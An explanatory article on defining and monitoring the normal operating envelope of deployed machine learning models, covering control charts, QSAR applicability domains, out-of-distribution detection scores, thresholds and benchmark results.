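# The normal operating envelope of a deployed machine learning model

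## What does it mean for a deployed model to operate normally?

The operating envelope of a machine learning model is the range of inputs, conditions and behaviour within which people expect the model to work normally. Once deployed, a model is used in conditions its builders never tested, such as when a camera gets a new lens or a hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients. Many of these changes are harmless but a few ruin the model's answers, and the operator needs the envelope to tell them apart.

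Three kinds of definition of normal operation are in use. Under a statistical definition, operation is normal when it resembles reference data, usually the model's training data. Under a tolerance-based definition, it is normal while a measured error or change stays within a margin set in advance. Under a normative definition, it is normal when it fits what a designer, an operator or the law has said the system is for or may do. A model can be operating normally under one of these definitions and abnormally under another at the same time.

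### Training, deployment and risk

A model is a function with many adjustable parameters. To build one that recognises road signs, engineers collect photographs, have people label each with the right answer, and adjust the parameters until the model's outputs match most of the labels. The labelled photographs are the training data. The engineers never write down what a stop sign looks like. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data are in effect the model's specification, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

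The training data are a sample from a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pair of input and right answer. Developers usually test the model on another sample from the same distribution, so a good score is evidence only about how the model performs on that distribution. Deployment means using the model on inputs for which nobody has the right answer yet. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

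To say how well a model does, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad one output is given the right answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. Risk is the expected loss over a distribution:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. No one can observe the risk directly, so an operator estimates it by averaging the loss over a finite batch of labelled cases. Risk also depends on where the model is used, so the same model can have a low error rate in one hospital and a high one in another.

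### What can change after deployment

The literature distinguishes two main kinds of change. In a covariate shift, according to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of right answers for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A stop sign is still a stop sign in the dark, but the model may well get worse at recognizing it.

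A semantic shift is a change in content. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as the appearance of classes absent from training. A classifier with no category for bicycles must misclassify even a clear photograph of one. (Some authors also use the term for changes in how often each label occurs, or in the relation between inputs and labels.) *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as separate axes, so a bicycle at night would be both.

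The National Academies point out that training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase if the rare cases become common. They mention medical imaging systems trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

Suppose, for example, that a model errs on 2% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of patients, the risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. At a hospital where they make up 40%, it is 9.2%. The risk more than triples even though every patient belongs to a type found in the training data.

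### Control limits and specification limits

Manufacturers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization's guide *Control charts* (2023) traces their standard tool, the control chart, to Walter Shewhart, who developed it in 1924. His method separates two sources of variation. Random causes are the many small influences always present in a process. Assignable causes are identifiable changes, such as a broken tool or a bad batch of material. A process is "in control" when only random causes are at work.

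To make the chart, an engineer measures samples at regular intervals and plots a statistic, such as the average of each sample, around a centre line. A control limit lies on either side, typically three standard deviations of the plotted statistic from the centre line. If the statistic follows a normal distribution and the process has not changed, about 99.73% of the points fall between the limits. ISO's *Control charts* (2019), the general part of the same series, defines a Shewhart control limit as one "determined statistically from the variation of the process due to the random causes alone".

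To set these limits, the engineer computes trial limits from the process's historical data, removes the stretches affected by a known fault, and repeats until the chart shows no signals. ISO warns that leaving the faulty stretches in makes the limits too wide and the chart less sensitive to later faults. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* (Prins, 2003) describes the approach as comparing what is happening today with what happened previously.

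A specification limit, or tolerance limit, comes instead from what the object is for. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines a tolerance limit as a "specified upper or lower bound of permissible quantity values of a property". A machined shaft, for example, may have limits on its diameter because it has to turn inside a bearing of a certain size.

Two lathes make shafts for the same bearing, which accepts diameters from 9.98 to 10.02 mm. The coarse lathe is stable but imprecise. The fine lathe is very precise, but the average diameter of its shafts has recently shifted. An engineer plots the diameter of each shaft, and the diameters follow a normal distribution.

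| | Coarse lathe | Fine lathe |
|---|---|---|
| Average diameter | 10.00 mm, unchanged | 10.00 mm, now moved to 10.01 mm |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 mm | 0.002 mm |
| Control limits | 9.97 to 10.03 mm | 9.994 to 10.006 mm |
| Shafts outside the control limits | 0.27% | about 98% |
| Shafts outside the tolerance | about 4.6% | about 0.3 per million |

The coarse lathe is in statistical control, but nearly one shaft in twenty is scrap because the machine's ordinary variation is too large for the job, not because anything has broken. *What is Process Capability?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a ratio for measuring this, the width of the tolerance divided by six standard deviations. For the coarse lathe, the ratio is 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67. A centred process needs a ratio of 1 to reduce rejects to 0.27%, and 1.33 to reduce them to 64 per million.

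Almost every point from the fine lathe sets off the alarm, even though almost every shaft fits. The alarm is still useful, because whatever moved the average by 0.01 mm may move it again, and another 0.01 mm would put half the shafts out of tolerance. Quality engineers also look at stability before rejects because the reject rate of an unstable process is a poor guide to its future reject rate. Similarly, a model's measured risk is a forecast only as long as the distribution stays the same.

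Neither set of limits can show whether the factory should be making this shaft at all. Measuring the diameter won't reveal whether the customer ordered a different part, or whether the shaft is going into a machine for which the factory has no approval. The National Academies draw a similar distinction between verification, which checks that engineers built a system correctly, and validation, which checks that they built the right one. The normative question includes validation but also covers permission, since the factory may have no right to sell a part that suits its purpose.

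The three questions overlap somewhat. A tolerance comes from someone's decision about what a part is for, so it has a normative origin. But applying a tolerance requires a measurement, while a statement of permitted use can exclude a job before anyone measures anything. Control limits also involve a decision. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls the customary false-alarm rate of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and says the choice depends on the amount of risk that management will accept.

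### The same three questions about a model

Under the statistical definition, a model's training data correspond to a process's past behavior. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) applies process-control ideas directly to models. The great practical advantage is that an operator can compare new inputs with earlier ones without knowing the right answers. However, an input that looks entirely familiar can still get a wrong output.

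The tolerance-based definition looks at the errors themselves. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a sensible warning should detect harmful shifts and ignore benign ones, under which performance does not degrade substantially. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, write the condition for an alarm as

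R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε

where R₀ is the risk under nominal conditions, R̄ₜ is the average risk over the time since deployment and ε is the tolerance. In the hospital example R₀ was 2.9%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a hospital with 40% rare cases (risk 9.2%) is over the line from the start. One with 20% rare cases (risk 5.6%) is not, although its patients plainly differ from the training data. The price of this definition is that someone has to supply right answers, or a trustworthy substitute for them, after deployment.

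Risk is an average, but an operator may want to assess a single input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. A looser definition requires only acceptable accuracy. Scope is specific to each model, so retraining the network will probably change it, even if the training data stay the same.

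Under the normative definition, a document or a decision sets the limits of normal operation. In safety engineering, these limits usually take the form of an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to function. If the ODD limits a driving system to motorways in daylight, driving at night is outside the envelope even if the system drives without error.

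"Normal" has three meanings in this field, partly because different people did the work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces stated operating conditions to system safety engineering and the comparison with training data to machine learning research, and finds that the approaches have developed largely in isolation.

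### What an envelope can bound

Whichever definition an operator adopts, there remains the matter of what to apply it to. The candidates are easy to confuse.

- A single input, such as one photograph or one patient's scan.
- A population of inputs, such as all the scans from one month. In the hospital example every scan could pass an individual check while the month as a whole fails.
- Surrounding conditions, such as weather, location or speed. Instruments other than the model can sometimes measure these. Where the check relies on another learned component, the National Academies warn, that component's errors become errors about whether the system is inside its domain.
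- An output, such as the position of a runway in an image. An output can be impossible on its face, whatever the input looked like.
- An action, meaning what the system does with the output. A diagnosis that is acceptable as a suggestion to a doctor may be unacceptable as an automatic prescription.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its "situation representation", which is the model's internal encoding of the scene. Monitoring the representation is meant to catch cases where an image looks valid and the model's output is confident, but the internal features that should support that output are missing.

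### Monitors and thresholds

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects a model's inputs or outputs while the model is in use. After a rejection, the larger system takes a safer action, such as discarding the prediction, slowing the vehicle or calling a person. Many monitors reduce each case to one number and compare it with a threshold, which in practice marks the edge of the envelope.

Any threshold allows two kinds of mistake, which ISO describes for control charts as a false signal when nothing has changed (a Type 1 error) and no signal when something has (a Type 2 error). Shewhart charts control only the false signals, because nobody can usefully estimate the chance of missing a future fault without knowing its size in advance. Similarly, the operator of a model can count false alarms on existing data but has no sample of future failures.

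*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) states that a good monitor should increase safety without decreasing availability, the system's ability to carry out its mission. In practice, increasing one usually decreases the other. For example, if a model makes 950 correct predictions and 50 wrong ones, a strict threshold might reject 40 of the wrong predictions but also 100 correct ones. Its availability cost, the share of all predictions that are correct but rejected, is 10%. A loose threshold might reject only 10 correct predictions, for an availability cost of 1%, but catch only 15 wrong ones. The better choice depends on how much harm missed errors and interruptions cause, which the monitor's scores don't measure.

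Whether a monitor's decision counts as a mistake depends on the definition of normal. For example, a monitor might reject an unfamiliar photograph that the model classified correctly. That is a success if the monitor's job is to find unfamiliar inputs, but a false alarm if its job is to find the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the second standard, judging a monitor only by whether it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. One practical reason it gives is that classifiers are rarely perfect, so even the training data often contain examples that the trained model gets wrong.

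## How does out-of-distribution detection draw the boundary?

Out-of-distribution detection uses the statistical definition of normal to monitor a model's inputs. A detector scores how closely an input resembles the reference data, and someone has to choose the data, the scoring method and the threshold for rejection. These choices are easiest to see in the small regression models that chemists use to predict toxicity.

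### The applicability domain of a toxicity model

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from numbers describing its molecules. These numbers, called descriptors, might include molecular weight and how readily the chemical dissolves in fat. Many QSARs are linear regressions, so the prediction is a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the descriptors.

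In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five things that a regulator should know about a QSAR. The third, in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), is "a defined domain of applicability", because a QSAR can give reliable predictions only for some kinds of structure, property and mechanism. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a QSAR result can replace a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain and three other conditions hold, according to REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*.

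In its guidance on the principles, the OECD (2007) gives an example. Suppose chemists know the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and fit a line relating the effect to molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are outside because methanol is lighter than all the training compounds and octanol is heavier. With one descriptor, the domain can be the range of the training data. With several descriptors, the ranges form a box, which may contain large regions with no training data. If all the heavy molecules in the training data dissolve readily in fat, a heavy molecule that doesn't can still be inside the box, although no training compound resembles it.

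A common alternative is leverage, which measures how far a compound lies from the centre of the training data:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

Here x is the list of the compound's descriptors, with a 1 added for the intercept. X is a table with one such row for each training compound, and the prime mark means swapping rows and columns. The formula accounts for how much each descriptor varies and how the descriptors vary together, so the heavy molecule that doesn't dissolve in fat would have high leverage.

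The usual limit, called the "warning leverage", is 3p/n, where n is the number of training compounds and p is the number of parameters. The OECD guidance defines p as the number of descriptors plus one, for the intercept. A model with five descriptors therefore has six parameters, and with 60 training compounds its limit is 3 × 6/60 = 0.3. The limit is three times the average leverage of the training compounds, which is p/n because their leverages always add up to p.

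For a regression with an intercept, h = (1 + D²)/n, where D is the distance from the centre in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. So h exceeds 3p/n exactly when D² exceeds 3p − 1, which means the size of the domain depends on the number of parameters but not the number of compounds. With 6 parameters, the edge lies about 4.1 standard deviations from the centre, whether there are 60 training compounds or 6,000. *In silico insights into the design of novel NR2B-selective NMDA receptor antagonists* describes a model with 6 parameters and only 26 training compounds. Its limit is 0.69, compared with 0.3 for 60 compounds, but both limits mark the same distance. A model with very little data therefore gets as wide a domain as one with a lot, even though its coefficients are less certain.

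All the compounds in that paper fell below the limit, and the paper concludes that their predicted activities are reliable. The OECD guidance warns against this inference, because a compound with low leverage can be outside the domain for other reasons, such as containing a toxic group of atoms absent from the training data. For example, many esters act as narcotics in aquatic organisms, but a halogen atom in the wrong position makes an ester chemically reactive and far more toxic, even though the ester's weight and solubility could still be ordinary.

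Conversely, a compound can have high leverage without being foreign to the training data. The guidance shows a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow with 86 training chemicals and a leverage limit of 0.07. Six of these chemicals exceed the limit, so the boundary excludes some of the data used to build the model.

The multiplier of three is a convention, and some studies use a different one. *Integrated In Silico Discovery of Thymoquinone Analogs Targeting the Keap1–Nrf2 Pathway* uses three, but *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones* uses 2.5. Software from Way2Drug sets the limit at a percentile of the training compounds' leverages, the 99th by default. In the example with 60 compounds, a multiplier of 2.5 would lower the limit from 0.3 to 0.25, so a compound with a leverage of 0.27 would no longer be inside the domain.

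### Scores from a classifier's outputs

An image classifier's earlier layers convert the pixels into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer converts the features into one number per class, called a logit. A larger logit means more evidence for that class. Designers can compute an OOD score from the logits, the features, or a separate model of the inputs.

The classifier converts its logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, and the simplest score is the largest of these probabilities:

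pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect both errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and their baseline was still hard to beat with newer methods. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation. It can be useful for ranking inputs even if predictions with a probability of 90% aren't right 90% of the time.

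Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how strongly the evidence favours one class over the others but ignores the total amount of evidence. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image the logits 11, 4 and 3, and a second image the logits 7, 0 and −1. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images get an MSP of 0.999.

The energy score keeps the information that MSP throws away:

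E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

T is a constant, usually 1. The energy is then roughly the negative of the largest logit, so low energy suggests a familiar input. The two images above have energies of about −11 and −7. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a very similar real pair. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

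They also show that MSP performs worse in such cases because its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit. For familiar inputs, the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel.

The connection between the energy and the probability density of the inputs is fairly loose, although Liu and colleagues call the two "theoretically aligned". Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities, and therefore not the usual training loss, so training on that loss doesn't determine the level of the energy. The score works to the extent that trained networks happen to give larger logits to familiar images.

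### Scores from distance and density

Other scores use the features directly. The Mahalanobis score fits a cloud of points to each class and measures the distance to the nearest one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write it as follows, although they reject the use of such scores for OOD detection:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)′

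Here e(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The minus sign makes familiar inputs score higher. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the nearest average by 5 on only the first feature scores −25. One that differs by 5 on only the second scores −0.25, because differences of that size are common for that feature.

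This is essentially leverage with a separate centre for each class, using features the network learned instead of descriptors a chemist chose. Like leverage, it can miss empty space near a centre. If the features of a class form a ring, an input in the middle gets the best possible score even though no training example is near it.

Nearest-neighbour distance handles the ring correctly. The detector stores the features of the training examples, finds the k-th closest one to the new input, and uses the distance as the score:

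s(x) = −‖e(x) − e(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, describe the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the training data as an indirect estimate of density, since neighbours are far away where data are sparse. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it requires storing the training features and searching them for every new input.

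The most direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) for the inputs, and use log p(x) as the score. Researchers have found that some of these models give higher likelihoods to OOD inputs than to familiar ones, as Li and colleagues note, even though this score seems to be exactly what the statistical definition calls for.

When an input consists of many numbers, a detector can accept abnormal inputs even if its density estimate is perfect. Suppose each input is 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every measurement is 0, but real samples almost never come close to that point and typically lie about 32 standard deviations away. A detector that rejects only low-density inputs would therefore accept an input of all zeros.

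### From a score to a decision

Engineers usually set the threshold by scoring familiar data left out of training and choosing the value that accepts 95% of it, which requires no OOD examples. With 1,000 examples and a score that is higher for familiar inputs, the threshold goes just above the 50th-lowest score. Shewhart's control limits use the same logic, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.27% instead of 5%.

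The 5% is an estimate. With 1,000 examples, the true rate will typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points through chance alone. More importantly, the examples have to represent the familiar data that the model will meet in use. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) state this assumption of their method explicitly in *TriScore*. If the examples come from one hospital's scanner and the model is used at another hospital, the false-alarm rate there could be far from 5%.

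FPR95 is one of the two main numbers researchers use to compare detectors. It is the false-positive rate when the detector accepts 95% of familiar data, so lower is better. Most papers treat "familiar" as the positive class, which means a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. The name is confusing because an engineer who uses the detector to raise alarms would call that a miss.

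The second number, AUROC, covers all thresholds at once. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of familiar inputs the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts at each threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

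FPR95 and AUROC can rank detection scores differently. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of textures, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). FPR95 is closer to what an operator needs because a deployed system must make a yes-or-no decision, and Diers and Pigorsch point out that a score alone isn't enough for that. But FPR95 is informative only if the operator intends to reject 5% of familiar inputs.

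### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark that standardises these comparisons. It treats one dataset as familiar and several others as either near-OOD or far-OOD. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), near-OOD data contain new classes that are similar in meaning to the familiar ones, while far-OOD data differ substantially in content or style, such as handwritten digits when the familiar data are photographs of objects.

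*RankOOD* (2025) reports results by dataset for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives AUROC in percent for MSP, Mahalanobis distance, and a version that combines Mahalanobis distances from several network layers.

| OOD data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.47 | 55.87 | 43.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 82.07 | 61.50 | 48.78 |
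| Handwritten digits (far) | 76.08 | 67.47 | 98.21 |
| House numbers (far) | 78.42 | 70.68 | 53.76 |
| Textures (far) | 77.32 | 76.26 | 69.75 |
| Places (far) | 79.22 | 63.15 | 42.27 |

The version with several layers is almost perfect on handwritten digits. On photographs of places it does worse than guessing, usually scoring them as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images. Someone who tested it only on digits would wrongly conclude that it works well. MSP never does very well or very badly.

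The corresponding error rates are high. In *AOE* (2026), MSP with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data has an FPR95 of 48.17% on near-OOD data and 31.72% on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100, the figures are 54.80% and 58.70%. At the usual threshold, this detector accepts between about a third and three fifths of the images it should reject. With CIFAR-100, it does slightly worse on the far data than on the near data, although a person would find the far data easier to tell apart from the familiar images.

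Newer detectors do much better on some of these tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its detector accepts only 0.01% of handwritten digits as familiar, but 60.10% of CIFAR-10 images. With ImageNet-1K, it accepts 18.17% of textures and 60.90% of NINCO, a near-OOD set. Near-OOD inputs are still a serious problem, and they probably matter more in practice, since few operators need a monitor to distinguish handwritten digits from photographs of animals.

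No detection score is best in every setting. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares about twenty methods on four familiar datasets, using three network designs for ImageNet-1K alone. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that several existing methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets, and reports that its method isn't the best on all of them either.

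Gursoy and Mansard tested detectors on images altered slightly to change the classifier's output. Several strong methods did little better than guessing on at least one network, and which network varied by method. Their own detector combines three signals: energy, how close the classifier's decision is to changing, and how much the output changes when they flip or crop the image. It had the best average AUROC of the methods they compared on all four networks, but the best AUROC in only 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against attacks designed to fool both.

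### When OOD inputs are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and a monitor rejects 5% of the familiar inputs and 80% of the OOD ones. Its FPR95 is 20%, well below the MSP results above.

| | OOD | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Accepted | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |
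| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises 50,750 alarms, of which 800 (1.6%) are correct, and misses 200 OOD inputs. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 846 hours to check them all.

In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD and the monitor rejects a share d of OOD inputs and a share a of familiar ones, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

A better score barely helps here if the threshold still rejects 5% of familiar data. A monitor that caught all 1,000 OOD inputs would raise 50,950 alarms, and only 2% would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the monitor rejected 0.1% of familiar inputs and still caught 80% of OOD ones, 44% of its alarms would be correct. But with the same score, changing the threshold to reject so few familiar inputs would also make the monitor miss more OOD ones.

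AUROC and FPR95 don't show this problem because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are. If half of the million inputs were OOD, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, so Hendrycks and Gimpel list a random detector's score next to each of their results. But that score reflects the proportion in the test, and an operator rarely knows the proportion in deployment.

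A monitor can still be useful when only a small share of its alarms are correct, depending on what each rejection leads to. Catching 800 bad inputs may justify 50,000 rejections if each one only means taking another photograph, but not if each one stops a train.

### What the statistics leave open

The formulas give exact answers, but someone must first choose the reference data, the representation and the acceptable false-alarm rate.

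Changing the reference data can change the result even when the images stay the same. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, the detector accepts 37.26% of CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 is familiar, but 60.10% of CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 is familiar. In real deployments, developers also have to decide whether the reference should be the data they collected or the conditions they designed the system for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, while a European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it but may still be OOD for the model. A monitor that uses the training data as its reference might reject both signs, though the car is supposed to handle the European one.

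Developers can also edit the reference data. The OECD's 2007 guidance says that it may be appropriate to remove high-leverage chemicals from a training set because they pull the regression line towards themselves. Removing them also shrinks the domain, so similar chemicals will fall outside it.

The representation determines what counts as a large difference. Suppose the reference is a patient who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg. Patient A is 180 cm and 70 kg, while patient B is 170 cm and 75 kg. If the detector uses plain distance in centimetres and kilograms, A is 10 units away and B is 5, so A is less familiar. In metres and kilograms, A is 0.1 away and B is still 5, so B is less familiar. Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the units because it divides by the spread of the data, but replacing weight with its logarithm would change that distance too. With learned features, the choice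 of representation is much harder to see. Gursoy and Mansard point out that one of their three signals depends on the coordinates of the features, so its value can change even if the classifier's answers stay the same.

A neural network learns features that help it separate its classes, so those features may not capture differences that didn't help with that task. Chemists, by contrast, can explain why they include a descriptor such as molecular weight.

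As with control charts, the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how serious the consequences of mistakes are. In *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023) consider a model that predicts fuel temperature in a nuclear reactor. They call it "difficult (and subjective)" to decide how far an input must be from the training data to count as OOD. In their method, the user specifies this distance by setting a width around every training point for each input variable, and the reliability score falls to 20% at the edge. For example, if a training point is at 0.5 and the width is 0.36, the edges are at 0.32 and 0.68. Chen and colleagues suggest narrow widths if the plant's stakeholders care most about safety, and wider ones if they care more about performance.

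*QSAR Models for Climate Impact Assessment* notes that there is still no single method for defining a chemical model's applicability domain, even though regulators should not use predictions outside it to support decisions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) doesn't prescribe a method either. It says that a narrower domain generally improves a model's measured performance, so developers can make a model look better by covering fewer chemicals. Under the framework, regulators should normally disregard a prediction for a chemical that is clearly outside the domain. If the chemical is close to the boundary, they consider other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar chemicals, and decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for the purpose.

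## Do these detectors find the inputs on which a model fails?

An OOD detector will catch a model's errors only if its score measures how unfamiliar an input is and the model fails on unfamiliar inputs. But a detector can score a familiar photograph as unfamiliar, and a model can be right about a photograph unlike anything in its training data.

### From a strange score to an unfamiliar input

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores can't establish whether an input came from a different distribution, which is what an operator wants to know, because they measure something else. Feature-based scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from the training features. Logit-based scores, such as MSP and energy, measure how unsure the model is about which of its classes to pick.

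A network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) shows the problem with features. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance separated photographs of dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. Training did not require the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. Logits have the same problem. A second network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

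A network with only three classes is easy to find fault with, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features. Real detectors aren't given the OOD examples in advance, but even with this advantage the oracle couldn't fully separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some features that a linear one can't.

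Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it uses all the features, although only a few of them distinguish familiar images from any particular OOD set. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD images to find these combinations, and the combinations that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs.

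Logit-based scores can be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, so a good model should be unsure which label to give. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the usual threshold.

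Li and colleagues found similar results for text. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Depending on the score, it accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset. The caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so it may have been right to accept many of them.

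Sometimes a detector scores poorly because the benchmark is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a near-OOD benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class from the model's own training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. However, ordinary detectors also fell short of an oracle on the paper's own data, which supports Li and colleagues.

### Outliers, ensembles, scale and generative models

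In outlier exposure, engineers add OOD images to the training data and train the model to give every class the same probability on them. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network, it became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits. However, its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that looked different from the training images.

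Engineers can instead add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. This approach needs examples that resemble the OOD inputs the model will receive.

Another popular method is to train an ensemble of several models on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is OOD. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited familiar data the models would agree, so disagreement would no longer identify the OOD inputs that still existed. They tested the idea on a network whose last layer had a range of plausible weights instead of fixed ones, and detection got worse as they added training data. This is decent evidence about last layers, but ensembles of whole networks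 may well still disagree when trained on any realistic amount of data.

Larger models help, but MSP is still a poor monitor. It accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50, a standard medium-sized network, and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet. Even the oracle had an error of more than 5% with the larger network's features.

Generative models estimate the density of familiar data directly, but that density alone doesn't determine whether an input is OOD. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the exact density of the familiar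 data gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while a model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 gives 92.1%. The exact density does worse because it is the same at −2 and 2, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar and an input of 2 is probably OOD.

The same thing happened with real images. When Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class's features and then deliberately worsened the fit, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. They also tested an image generator trained on ImageNet, which did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures.

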